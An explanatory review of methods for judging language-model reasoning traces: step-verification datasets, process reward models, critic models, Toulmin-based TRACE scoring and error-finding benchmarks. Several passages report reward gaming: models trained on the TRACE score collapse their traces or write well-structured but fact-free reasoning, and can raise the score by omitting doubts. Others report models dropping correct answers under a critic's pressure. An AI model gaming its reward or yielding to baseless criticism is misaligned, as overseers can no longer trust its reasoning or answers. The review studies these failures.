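Jacovi and colleagues built the REVEAL dataset from 3,360 reasoning steps written by three language models. Annotators judged whether paragraphs from Wikipedia supported the factual steps and, separately, whether the logical steps followed from earlier ones. The researchers then gave both tasks to automatic verifiers and scored them out of 100. A classifier trained to tell whether one sentence supports another had the best score of any verifier on the evidence task, 88.4, but the worst on the logic task, 47.3. Calling every step valid would have scored about 45 on the logic task.

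General language models had a smaller gap. Google's PaLM 2 scored 85.9 on evidence and 77.6 on logic, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 81.4 and 59.4. One model can therefore handle both reasonably well, but a high score on evidence does not guarantee a high score on logic.

The models that wrote the steps had the opposite weakness. In 77.3% of their answers, at least one step lacked full support from the evidence, but only 18.5% contained a step that did not follow. Of 40 unsupported steps the researchers examined, 21 were true. In most of those cases the paragraphs were relevant, but confirming the step took further reasoning or background knowledge.

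An evaluator's skill at judging validity can also differ from its skill at judging coherence. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to maths problems, had GPT-4o add particular kinds of error to them, and tested 25 evaluators. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 71.6 at spotting steps that contradicted other steps, but 47.4 on steps with a missing condition, where random guessing would score 50. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 69.7 and 62.5, and for people, who scored 85.0 and 81.6, so again its size depends on the evaluator.

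The clearest evidence concerns validity and utility, because Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to judge steps by each standard. They trained one evaluator on 860,000 examples labeled by the continuation method, which measures utility, and another on 264,000 examples in which people had marked each step right or wrong. They tested both on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution.

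| Training labels | Accuracy of chosen answers | Finding the first wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, from continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Validity, from people | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The evaluator trained on utility was slightly better at choosing answers but much worse overall at finding mistakes, despite having over three times as many examples. On school-level word problems, though, it was better at finding mistakes, scoring 74.0 to the other evaluator's 68.2. On olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 to the other's 44.3, and it reported an error in nearly half of the solutions that had none. The labels may explain this, because a model that continues from a good step on a hard problem will often fail anyway, which makes the step look bad.

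Choosing among eight solutions is a crude test, though. Taking the most common of the eight answers, with no evaluator, scored 66.2 and beat both. Song and colleagues compared seven evaluators and found almost no relation between how well they chose answers and how well they judged steps. But the evaluators' averages for choosing answers all lay between 72.7 and 75.1, so small chance differences could easily have changed their order.

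All these evaluators are far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, which would probably score higher on all of these tests. Better models will not necessarily close the gap between utility and validity, because part of it comes from the labels. A stronger model recovers from false steps more often, and each recovery counts toward labeling a false step correct. Zhang and colleagues got better results by having a second model read the steps and judge them directly, then keeping only the examples (about 40%) in which it agreed with the continuation method on where the error was.

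### When a computer checks every step

Mathematicians can test validity far more strictly than any of these evaluators by writing a proof in a formal language. In Lean, the best-known such language, a program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already established. The program would reject a step such as 120 ÷ 6 = 30.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the 17-million-line proof with Claude, the company's model. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Every step is valid. The steps are also coherent in a strict sense, since Lean rejects any step that uses something the proof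 or its libraries have not already supplied. People still have to check groundedness by confirming that the formal statement at the end expresses what Riemann conjectured.

People may still be unable to follow the argument. Reading the first version at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. Five days after its release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same pace. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with his own computer checks. Lean accepts both, although the first is more than 200 times as long. Lean also doesn't require any explanation of why a step is there, and it will accept a true result that the rest of the proof never uses.

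The check also doesn't measure how well Alpöge and Claude conducted the search. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how someone comes upon an idea) from the context of justification (how the idea can be supported). The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, and the dream was not evidence for it.

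A Lean proof contains only the justification for a result. If a model wrote up Trace 3 in Lean, the proof would leave out the idea of averaging 6 and 3 and the reason it was ruled out. We know about the search for the Riemann proof from other sources, such as Alpöge's recollection that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

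Reichenbach left discovery to psychologists because he thought logic did not apply to it. Dewey's account implies that it does, since most of his five steps are advice on how to search well. The distinction between discovery and justification matters for traces because a model writes a trace while it is still looking for the answer, and evaluators then read it as an argument for that answer. Groundedness, validity and coherence are mainly standards of justification. They measure whether reasoning is defensible much more than whether it is revisable. One model might reach a proof by testing its ideas and rejecting the failures for good reasons. Another might reach the same proof by blindly generating a million attempts and keeping the one that Lean accepted. Every step of the proof would get the same marks in both cases.

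## Standards for the structure of a whole argument

An argument can pass every check on its individual steps and still rest on an unstated rule. In Trace 1 of the tap problem, the model goes from separate rates of 20 and 40 litres an hour to a combined rate of 60. The step is valid, but it assumes that the flows from the two taps add up. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed identifying such assumptions by asking what role each part of an argument plays. He based this approach on the law court, where testimony, statutes and claims to exemption bear on a verdict in different ways.

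### Toulmin's six parts

Toulmin imagined someone defending a claim against a challenger. The challenger first asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the answer supplies the data. The challenger may accept the data and still ask, "How do you get there?" The answer to this second question is a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from data of this kind to a claim of this kind. In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

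*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains the other three parts with the same example. The backing gives the reason the warrant holds, which here is the nationality laws. The qualifier gives the strength of the conclusion ("presumably"). The rebuttal names circumstances that would defeat the conclusion, such as Harry having become an American. Trace 1 has the same structure, though most of it is unwritten.

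| Part | In Trace 1 | Does the trace state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Together the taps fill the tank in 2 hours | Yes |
| Data | The tank holds 120 litres; tap A fills it in 6 hours and tap B in 3 | Yes |
| Warrant | The rates of taps that run together add up | No, but it uses the rule |
| Backing | Volumes of water add up, so the amounts delivered in an hour do too | No |
| Qualifier | "Certainly", within the terms of the puzzle | No |
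| Rebuttal | Unless the taps share a pipe and opening both lowers the pressure | No |

An evaluator can use the step-by-step standards to check whether something is wrong, and Toulmin's parts to help locate a disagreement. *GroundWork* (2026) notes that a reader can accept the evidence but question the warrant, or add a rebuttal without rejecting the whole argument. A plumber might agree with every number in Trace 1 but doubt the warrant, because the taps in a real house often share a pipe. In Trace 2, the problem is in the data. In Trace 3, the model gives up a warrant, the rule that two taps take the average of their times. If it had dropped only the answer of 4.5 hours, it might have averaged again on the next problem.

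Including rebuttals in an argument's structure also helps make it revisable, because a rebuttal is a condition, stated in advance, that should change the conclusion. If Trace 1 had included "unless one of the taps is a drain", the model would at least have written down the condition under which adding the rates fails.

Toulmin developed his model for arguments whose rules have exceptions. Verheij quotes Toulmin's remark that, as a model for logicians, the solution to a mathematical problem "could hardly be less representative". Toulmin's model is therefore less useful for a school puzzle than for a question such as whether a food additive is safe, where the qualifier may be the most important word in the answer. What counts as backing depends on the field. A lawyer cites statutes for a rule about nationality, while a zoologist cites a system of classification for the rule that whales are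 mammals.

Two of Toulmin's observations cause problems for automating his analysis. People usually state their data and leave their warrants implicit. The same sentence can also give information in one argument and license a step in another, so its wording alone may not show whether it is data or a warrant.

### A score for argument structure

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, ICML, 2026) uses Toulmin's parts to score traces automatically, without a reference answer. A program splits the trace into sentences, and a small classifier gives each sentence whichever of eight labels fit. Six of the labels are Toulmin's parts. The other two, from Flavell's work on metacognition, are monitoring (such as noticing a possible mistake) and evaluation (judging whether the reasoning is correct).

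The program then calculates two quantities. The first, state validity, measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. The list contains claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation on their own, plus five pairs, such as claim with data. The program finds the approved combination closest to the sentence's labels, then divides the number of labels the two share by the number that appear in either. A sentence labelled only as a claim scores 1, and one labelled as a claim and a qualifier scores 0.5. No approved combination includes qualifier, rebuttal or monitoring, so a sentence with only those labels scores 0. State validity is the average score over all sentences.

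The second quantity, transition coherence, depends on which labels follow which:

C = ½ × ((good − bad) ÷ total + 1)

Transitions from data to a claim and from a rebuttal to a claim are good. Transitions from one qualifier to another are bad, as are those from monitoring to a qualifier, which Kim and Yang regard as unproductive hesitation. All other transitions are neutral and count only toward the total.

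TRACE score = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

Suppose a trace has a state validity of 0.6 and ten transitions, of which five are good and one is bad. Its transition coherence is ½ × (4 ÷ 10 + 1) = 0.7, and its score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63. Kim and Yang give state validity a weight of 0.7 and transition coherence a weight of 0.3 because they think sentences must work as parts of an argument before their order matters. They also found these weights performed close to the best of those they tried.

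The score is only as reliable as the classifier's labels. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, and the classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.67. It did best on qualifiers (0.82), which often come with words such as "perhaps", and worst on warrants (0.55), the most distinctive part of Toulmin's framework. It also can't label a warrant that the model never wrote down.

### What the tests found

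Kim and Yang scored 26,320 reasoning traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. For each of the 273 pairs of model and benchmark, they compared the average score with the share of correct answers. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Within individual models, the correlation across benchmarks ranged from 0.78 to 0.91. Trace length had a correlation of −0.15 with the share of correct answers.

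They also tested whether the score could predict which of two models' responses a judge model, GPT-4.1, would prefer. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Category | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.4% |
| Coding | 55.8% |
| Creative writing | 50.0% |

In a third test, they added the TRACE score to the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training with rewards for right answers and longer traces raised the model's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.9%, and adding the TRACE score raised it to 84.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, adding the score raised accuracy less, from 57.9% to 59.9%.

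The gain on GSM8K is large, but better argument structure may not have caused it. The training compared four attempts at each question. When all four were right, they received the same accuracy reward, so any additional graded reward would affect what the model learned. Training a second model with the labels shuffled would help show whether the structure mattered.

In Kim and Yang's preliminary runs, when the TRACE score was the only reward, the model's traces shrank to a single claim, a little evidence and no hedging. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that had nothing to do with the facts. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced both problems.

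### Why the correlation says little about a single trace

In a plain-language summary of *TRACE*, Kim and Yang write that "AI systems that reasoned more logically gave more accurate answers." The correlation of 0.74 can't support that claim on its own, because each of the 273 points is an average over as many as 100 traces, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Models tend to make more mistakes and express more doubt on harder benchmarks, so average scores would rise and fall with accuracy even if the score could not separate good from bad reasoning on any particular question.

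Comparing models on the same questions removes much of that effect. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 32%, but their average TRACE scores were nearly the same, at 0.581 and 0.582.

Kim and Yang also compared traces that ended in right and wrong answers within six subject areas. Traces with right answers had higher average scores in all six, by between 0.038 and 0.071. These gaps are small compared with the differences between benchmarks, across which GPT-OSS-120B's averages ranged from 0.497 to 0.773. Part of each gap may also reflect question difficulty, since the mathematics and logic group, for example, contains both AIME and the easier GSM8K. A stricter test would compare right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same question. Even success on that test would show only that the score predicts right answers, and researchers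 would still need to compare it with human judgments of the steps to show that it detects sound reasoning.

The 0.74 is probably also somewhat inflated, because Kim and Yang tried many possible lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one whose scores had the highest correlation with benchmark accuracy. Testing that list on new benchmarks would give a fairer estimate.

### False premises and expressed doubt

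The tap traces show how the score can go wrong. Suppose the classifier treats each intermediate result as data for the final claim and labels the traces as follows.

| Trace | Labels, sentence by sentence | State validity | Transition coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data; data; data; claim | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Data; data; data; claim | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Claim and qualifier; rebuttal; evaluation; data and claim | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
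| 4 | Data; data; data; claim; monitoring; no label | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Traces 1 and 2 tie because the classifier labels a rate as data even when it is false. Trace 4 rightly loses marks for its empty check, which a count of reflective phrases would have rewarded. But Trace 3 comes last, although it is the only one in which the model tests an idea and changes course for a good reason. If the classifier also labelled Trace 3's second sentence as data, its score would rise to about 0.66, still far below the score of Trace 2, which contains two false rates.

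Kim and Yang report real cases of both kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked, among other things, whether oxygen reacts faster or slower in acidic solutions. It reasoned that acid supplies more protons, that protons speed up the reaction, and that oxygen therefore reacts faster. The premise about protons was an overgeneralisation and the answer was wrong, but the trace still scored 0.86.

The other case concerns a young man who had been withdrawn for six weeks and believed aliens were sending him messages through the television. GPT-OSS-20B correctly diagnosed schizophreniform disorder, but its trace scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang describe the reasoning as stalled by uncertainty and attribute the right answer to recalled knowledge. The trace is better than that description suggests, because the model considered two other diagnoses and gave a reason for setting each aside. The question mentioned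 no stressful event that would point to a brief reactive psychosis, and six weeks was too short for schizophrenia. The trace's sentences about these two diagnoses both scored 0 for state validity, although Kim and Yang's own table marks them as valid. Dewey's doctor, who keeps rival diagnoses in mind until the examination is complete, would have lost marks in the same way.

Kim and Yang reply to the first problem that the score is meant to measure an argument's structure, not its truth. They present it as a complement to other methods, best suited to tasks that depend more on reasoning than on recalled facts. On doubt, they argue that too much hesitation usually signals uncertainty rather than useful self-control, and that a low score can flag a right answer that the model might not reproduce on a slightly different question. The method also gives some credit for productive doubt, because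 it counts a move from monitoring or a rebuttal to a claim as a good transition.

This is a reasonable defence of using the score as a quick warning sign, but a weaker defence of using it to define good reasoning or train models. A sentence that raises a doubt lowers the score through the larger of the two weights, while resolving the doubt raises the score through the smaller one. A model trained on the score can therefore improve it by leaving doubts out of the trace, whether or not it has resolved them.

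Toulmin's model doesn't require this treatment of doubt. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a judge model uses the same six parts to give advice on value conflicts a score from 1 to 5. It checks whether the response addresses the main trade-offs (rebuttals) and the constraints (qualifiers). GPT-OSS-20B lost marks for sentences that would probably have earned some under this judge's instructions.

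### Scoring the response to opposition

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2025) tests how a model responds to an objection. Its method, SIEV, borrows three stages from the tradition of the philosopher Hegel. A model answers a question and gives its reasoning (the thesis). A second copy of the model criticises that answer and proposes another (the antithesis). The first copy reads the criticism and answers again (the synthesis).

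The main measure combines the accuracy of the final answers with how often the critic really disagreed:

dialectic score = final accuracy × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of questions on which the critic gave a different answer)

On GSM8K, GPT-5-chat was right 96.4% of the time before the criticism and 56.2% after it. The critic gave a different answer on 85.2% of the questions, so the score is 56.2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.852) = 53.7. OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.1% to 93.6% and scored 92.3. Abbasloo tested 21 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and every model was less accurate on average after the criticism.

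The method reveals a difference between GPT-5-chat and o3 that their first answers did not show. The meaning of this difference depends on the instructions. The critic is instructed to oppose the answer "no matter what", even if it believes the answer is correct. On GSM8K, 19 of the 21 models were right at least 93% of the time at first, so a critic that proposed a different answer was nearly always wrong. In the tap problem, this would be like responding to Trace 1 by claiming that the answer is 4.5 hours. There is nothing to reconcile, and a good reasoner should keep the answer of 2 hours and explain why. However, the next prompt instructs the model to "update your answer", so some of the decline may come from models following instructions.

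On GSM8K, SIEV mostly measures resistance to bad reasons, but being revisable also requires accepting good ones. A version of GPT-5-chat that ignored every criticism would keep its accuracy of 96.4% and score 92.1, almost level with o3. Abbasloo does sort the results by whether each of the three answers was right, so readers can look separately at cases where the critic was correct. In one of them, GPT-5 answered a physics question incorrectly, received the right answer from the critic, and kept its own.

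In the GSM8K experiments that paired different models, GPT-5's final accuracy was also 5.4 to 14 points higher when another model wrote the criticism than when a copy of GPT-5 did. Abbasloo warns against concluding that criticism from other models makes GPT-5 reason better, since the gain may come from differences in style. The critic's disagreement rate doesn't measure whether its objections were good, and final accuracy depends only on the answer, not on the argument for it.

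### Recording an argument instead of scoring it

Toulmin's analysis was useful mainly because it showed which part of an argument was in dispute, and a single number loses that information. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) instead proposes a standard format for recording an argument, with separate fields for the claim, the evidence, the warrants, the reasons against and the verdict. Kim and Yang's score is also called TRACE and also draws on Toulmin, but the two have nothing else in common. Chang and Chang's format is meant for AI systems that act on their conclusions. Its central rule is that such a system may not save a memory or approve a plan without a record to justify it.

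The record also marks each part as stated by the author, supplied by the author when asked, contradicted by the author, reconstructed by the evaluator, or absent. This guards against treating the evaluator's additions as the author's reasoning, a mistake that is easy to make with Toulmin's model. An evaluator who fills in the warrant of Trace 1 has improved the argument but has not shown that the model would have given the same warrant, so the record would mark it as reconstructed.

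Chang and Chang illustrate the format with the argument that students who take music lessons score higher in maths, so schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores. The argument contains three claims that need different kinds of support.

- Students who take lessons score higher. The evaluator provisionally accepts this if the data support it.
- Lessons raise the scores. The evaluator defers judgment, because family income could explain both the lessons and the scores, and names a randomised trial as the kind of evidence that would help.
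- Schools should fund lessons for this purpose. The evaluator rejects this as stated, because it depends on the second claim and ignores alternatives such as maths tutoring.

Kim and Yang's method would probably label the original sentence as data with a claim, which is an approved pair, and give it full marks for state validity. The option to defer also addresses the complaint that Dewey made every inquiry end in acceptance or rejection.

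The format suits revisable reasoning because it records what is missing and what changed. In another invented example, a rescue system predicts a 92% chance that a boat can get through a flooded channel, but the conditions are unlike those the model covers. The system defers the decision and sends a drone to look. When the drone finds debris, the system adds a revised record that rejects the route and leaves the original forecast in place. A later reader can see that the conclusion changed and which observation changed it.

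The proposal has no experimental results yet. Chang and Chang describe the examples as illustrations and list findings that would count against their design, such as a single request to a language model producing records as good as those from their eight-stage procedure. They also deny that there is an objective number for reasoning quality, so the format can't rank models as the two scores do.

Filling in the fields still takes judgment, often a language model's. Chang and Chang acknowledge that automatic checks on a record can't establish whether its contents are true. A record of Trace 2 could list 30 litres an hour as the evidence for each tap and pass every check, unless one of the checks divided 120 by 6.

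## How the first error in a trace is found

To catch the false rate in Trace 2, someone has to check each step in order against the question. Researchers who automate this work usually look only for the first error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why. A model had to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° equals cos 568°. It correctly subtracted 360 to get cos 208°, then used the false rule that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) to turn this into cos(−28°). Next it replaced cos(−28°) with cos 28°.

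That last replacement is a true identity, but it uses a value that is already wrong (n should be 152), so annotators could disagree about whether the step is correct. Zheng and colleagues avoid this disagreement by labelling only the earliest error.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state the rule more formally in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They label prefixes, each consisting of the question and every step up to a given point. A prefix is faulty if it contains an error anywhere, so every longer prefix is faulty too, and the first error is the step where the label changes. In Trace 2 the label changes at "Tap A gives 30 litres an hour". The later sum, 30 + 30 = 60, is correct, but the prefix ending there is still faulty because it includes the earlier error.

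This rule does not account for traces that recover after an error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that reasoning models often correct their mistakes later in the trace. For each step, their scorer estimates the probability that it breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs unsound reasoning.

P(sound after the step) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(unsound before) × repair

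Suppose a model flatly asserts that the taps take 4.5 hours and then withdraws the claim. If the assertion has a break probability of 0.9, the probability that the reasoning is sound falls from 1 to 0.1. If the withdrawal has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. Under the first-error rule, the trace stays faulty to the end because the model once committed itself to something false. Gan and colleagues instead track whether the argument the model now maintains is sound, which is closer to what revisable reasoning requires.

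Gan and colleagues' method has a weakness, because part of its training data has labels only for the final answer. In Trace 2, the second false rate cancels the first and the answer is right, so training on that trace would teach the scorer to count the second mistake as a repair. They reduce the problem by using examples that a language model had already filtered for quality.

### People, scoring models and critics

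The earliest step labels came from people. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on the process with feedback on the outcome for school-level word problems. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators mark the steps of mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad, stopping at the first bad one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is still a standard source of training data. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) note that manual labeling is slow and expensive, and that annotators qualified by matching reference labels more than 75% of the time, so many labels could be wrong.

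A process reward model learns from such labels to score steps without a person. It is usually a language model in which a small classifier takes the place of the part that predicts the next token. Software inserts a marker after every step, and at each marker the model outputs the probability that the step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. An evaluator can take the first step whose score falls below a threshold, or combine the scores. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, combine them like this:

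P(first error at step j) = P(step j is wrong) × P(each earlier step is right), multiplied together

For example, a trace might have three steps, which put the flow from tap A at 20 litres an hour, from tap B at 30, and from both together at 50. If the model scores the steps' probabilities of being correct as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability that the first error is at the second step is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability that it is at the first step is 0.1, that it is at the third is 0.054, and that there is no error is 0.126.

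A critic model is a general language model prompted to read the numbered steps and return the number of the first wrong one, or −1 if all are correct. It needs no step labels, and it can explain what is wrong instead of only giving a score. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that critics did better than the process reward models then available, most of which performed poorly on problems harder than those in their training data.

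Part of a critic's success could come from guessing early steps, because errors in these solutions tend to occur there. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests for this. On faulty traces, a rule that used only a step's position could find the first error 19% to 23% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small critic, found it 52% of the time on school-level problems and 33% on olympiad problems. Even a weak critic was therefore using the content of the steps, though it beat the position rule by only about ten percentage points on the olympiad problems.

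Some newer scorers write out a justification before giving a verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check four things about every step: whether it fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it still serves the question, and whether its logic and arithmetic are right. After these checks, the model marks the step correct or incorrect, and that mark is part of its input when it judges the next step.

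Without the later steps, the scorer found the first error in 49.2% of cases and pointed to the wrong step in 37.6%. With them, it pointed to the wrong step in only 15.7%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute this drop largely to detours that the reasoning model later resolved. In Trace 3, for example, the first line contains a bad idea, but the later lines show the model testing and dropping it. However, reading ahead could also mislead a scorer about Trace 2, where a correct ending makes the false rates look harmless.

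A justification makes the verdict easier for a person to check, but it is also a reasoning trace and has the same uncertainties as any other. The last stage of GPRM's training used an outcome-based reward, so that stage did not directly grade the written analysis.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are scarce, so most training data comes from the cheaper continuation method, which the Math-Shepherd dataset made popular. This method scores each step by the fraction of continuations sampled from it that reach the known answer.

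Suppose a model is given Trace 2 up to and including "Tap A gives 30 litres an hour" and finishes it eight times. If six of the eight continuations end in "2 hours", the step scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, which is high for a false step. Some of the six may have gone back and corrected the rate, and others may have given tap B the matching false rate, as Trace 2 does.

The score therefore measures utility, not validity, a criticism that both Pisano and Navigli and Jia and colleagues make of the method.

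The fraction of continuations that succeed is also a rough estimate of utility. If the true chance of success is 0.75, eight continuations will produce exactly six successes only about 31% of the time.

The result also depends on which model writes the continuations. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the error in a score into two parts. The first is the scorer's error in predicting how often the model that supplied its training labels would succeed. The second is the difference between that model and the one whose reasoning is being evaluated. When they had a small 2-billion-parameter model finish solutions to problems that included images, it succeeded less often than the scores predicted. The gap was wider on a set of problems unlike the training data.

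Researchers have tried several ways around these problems.

Jia and colleagues drop the continuations and train on final answers alone, treating a trace as only as sound as its worst step. When they gave the whole trace the error probability of its worst prefix, the scorer learned to judge only the last prefix, which contains all the others, and gave the same meaningless score to every earlier one. They instead use a weighted average that includes every prefix and gives more weight to those that look faulty. The resulting scorers found errors better than others trained only on final answers. But the method assumes that a right answer means every step was right. Trace 2 reaches the right answer despite two false rates, so training on it would teach the scorer to accept both.

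Pisano and Navigli get exact labels by using planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi instead of ordinary mathematics, because a program can work out the consequences of any move. A move scores 0 if it is impossible, 0.25 if it puts the goal out of reach, 0.5 if the solver will have to undo it, 0.75 if it is legal but wasteful, and 1 if it is on a shortest solution. They produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 puzzles. The labels contain no sampling noise, but the scale mixes validity with usefulness, since 0 marks an invalid move and the higher scores measure how useful a valid move is.

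Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a general language model assigns to each sign, judging many traces together so that each trace informs the judgments of the others. They then train a scorer to match these joint judgments. On the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, the scorer's F1 score was 39.8, compared with 26.6 for the same language model judging traces one at a time. This suggests that ordinary language models already contain some information about which steps are wrong, and that judging each trace alone doesn't fully extract it.

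### Scorers that report their own uncertainty

An ordinary process reward model gives 0.75 to a step whether it has seen thousands of similar cases or none. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a scorer to output a second number, κ (kappa), for how concentrated its belief is. In training, the scorer has to make the observed count of successes likely, such as 12 out of 16, instead of matching the fraction exactly. The uncertainty of a score μ (mu) is then:

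σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

For a score of 0.75, the uncertainty is 0.19 when κ is 4 and 0.06 when κ is 49. Someone using the scorer might act on the score when κ is 49 but ask for more attempts when it is 4.

Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with images, using scorers to choose the best of 16 solutions. Taking uncertainty into account made the chosen answers 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on average, depending on the underlying model. When the system could also stop once one solution was reliably ahead, it used up to a third fewer tokens than when it always generated 16, and it was still more accurate.

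Qiao and colleagues use several scorers instead of one. They give more weight to the scorers that seem most reliable for each step, then shift weight toward the lower scores to offset the overestimates for weaker models.

Both methods estimate how likely the model is to reach a right answer. A scorer could correctly estimate, with high confidence, that 75% of continuations from the false step in Trace 2 would succeed, without detecting that the step is false. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues report that their method preserved the ability to detect wrong steps, and the gains they claim are in choosing answers.

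### Four tests for error finders

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to math problems that range from school level to olympiad level. A language model first re-divided each solution so that every step contained one complete piece of reasoning. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error, with a reference solution available. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors, even in solutions that reached the right answer.

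An evaluator has to find the exact step in a faulty trace and report no error in a fault-free one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two kinds of trace:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on fault-free) ÷ (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on fault-free)

With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9, F1 is 1.08 ÷ 1.5 = 0.72, below the ordinary average of 0.75. The difference grows as the accuracies move apart. On the Omni-MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B recognised 96.3% of the fault-free traces but located only 19.0% of the errors, so its F1 was 31.7%. An evaluator that approved every trace would score 0 because it would locate no errors.

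PRMBench, which uses planted errors, covers more kinds of error. Song and colleagues group its tests into simplicity (redundant or circular steps), soundness (steps that are false or contradict others) and sensitivity (missing conditions and misleading details). Planting an error makes its location certain, but errors that GPT-4o inserts on request may not resemble those that models make on their own.

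Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, far fewer than a reasoning model writes. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, which has 1,236 traces that average 4,418 tokens in 16 sections and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Annotators recorded separately whether each section tried a new strategy, whether it helped toward the answer and whether it contained an error. This suits traces such as Trace 3, because a section can change direction or reach a dead end without containing a mistake.

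In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the ProcessBench task outside mathematics. They collected 3,595 traces by 15 models in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators located the first error in each trace and recorded its type.

The table gives results for some of the best evaluators. A dash means that neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a score. The LSR-Ben column is an average over the nine subjects. "Thinking" means that the critic wrote a long trace of its own before answering.

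| Evaluator | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, thinking | Critic | 84.4 | – | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Critic | 81.0 | – | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | Critic | 80.1 | – | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | – | 37.4 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model that writes a justification | 75.8 | 74.6 | – |
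| VersaPRM (8B) | Process reward model | 51.5 | – | 34.1 |

The oldest critic in the table, which OpenAI released in 2024, has the top score on ProcessBench. This is weak evidence that critics have got worse, because the experiments used different settings and the table omits the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. The ranking also depends on the test. GPRM-14B scores 12 points below o1-mini on ProcessBench but almost 6 points above it on PRMBench.

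### Outside mathematics

Every evaluator that Sun and colleagues tested did worse outside mathematics. The best critic's score fell by 20 points and the best process reward model's by 41. Most process reward models are trained only on mathematics, which probably explains much of the difference. VersaPRM, whose training covered other fields, came second among the process reward models on LSR-Ben despite its small size and modest score in mathematics. The scorer that Pisano and Navigli trained partly on planning puzzles averaged 28.8 on LSR-Ben, compared with 26.5 for a scorer of the same size trained only on mathematics.

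The two kinds of evaluator also fail differently. Sun and colleagues compared how the four best of each handled faulty traces, with the critics answering without thinking.

| | Flagged a step before the real error | Passed over the real error |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward models | 22.7% | 52.7% |
| Critics | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 41.7% | 18.1% |

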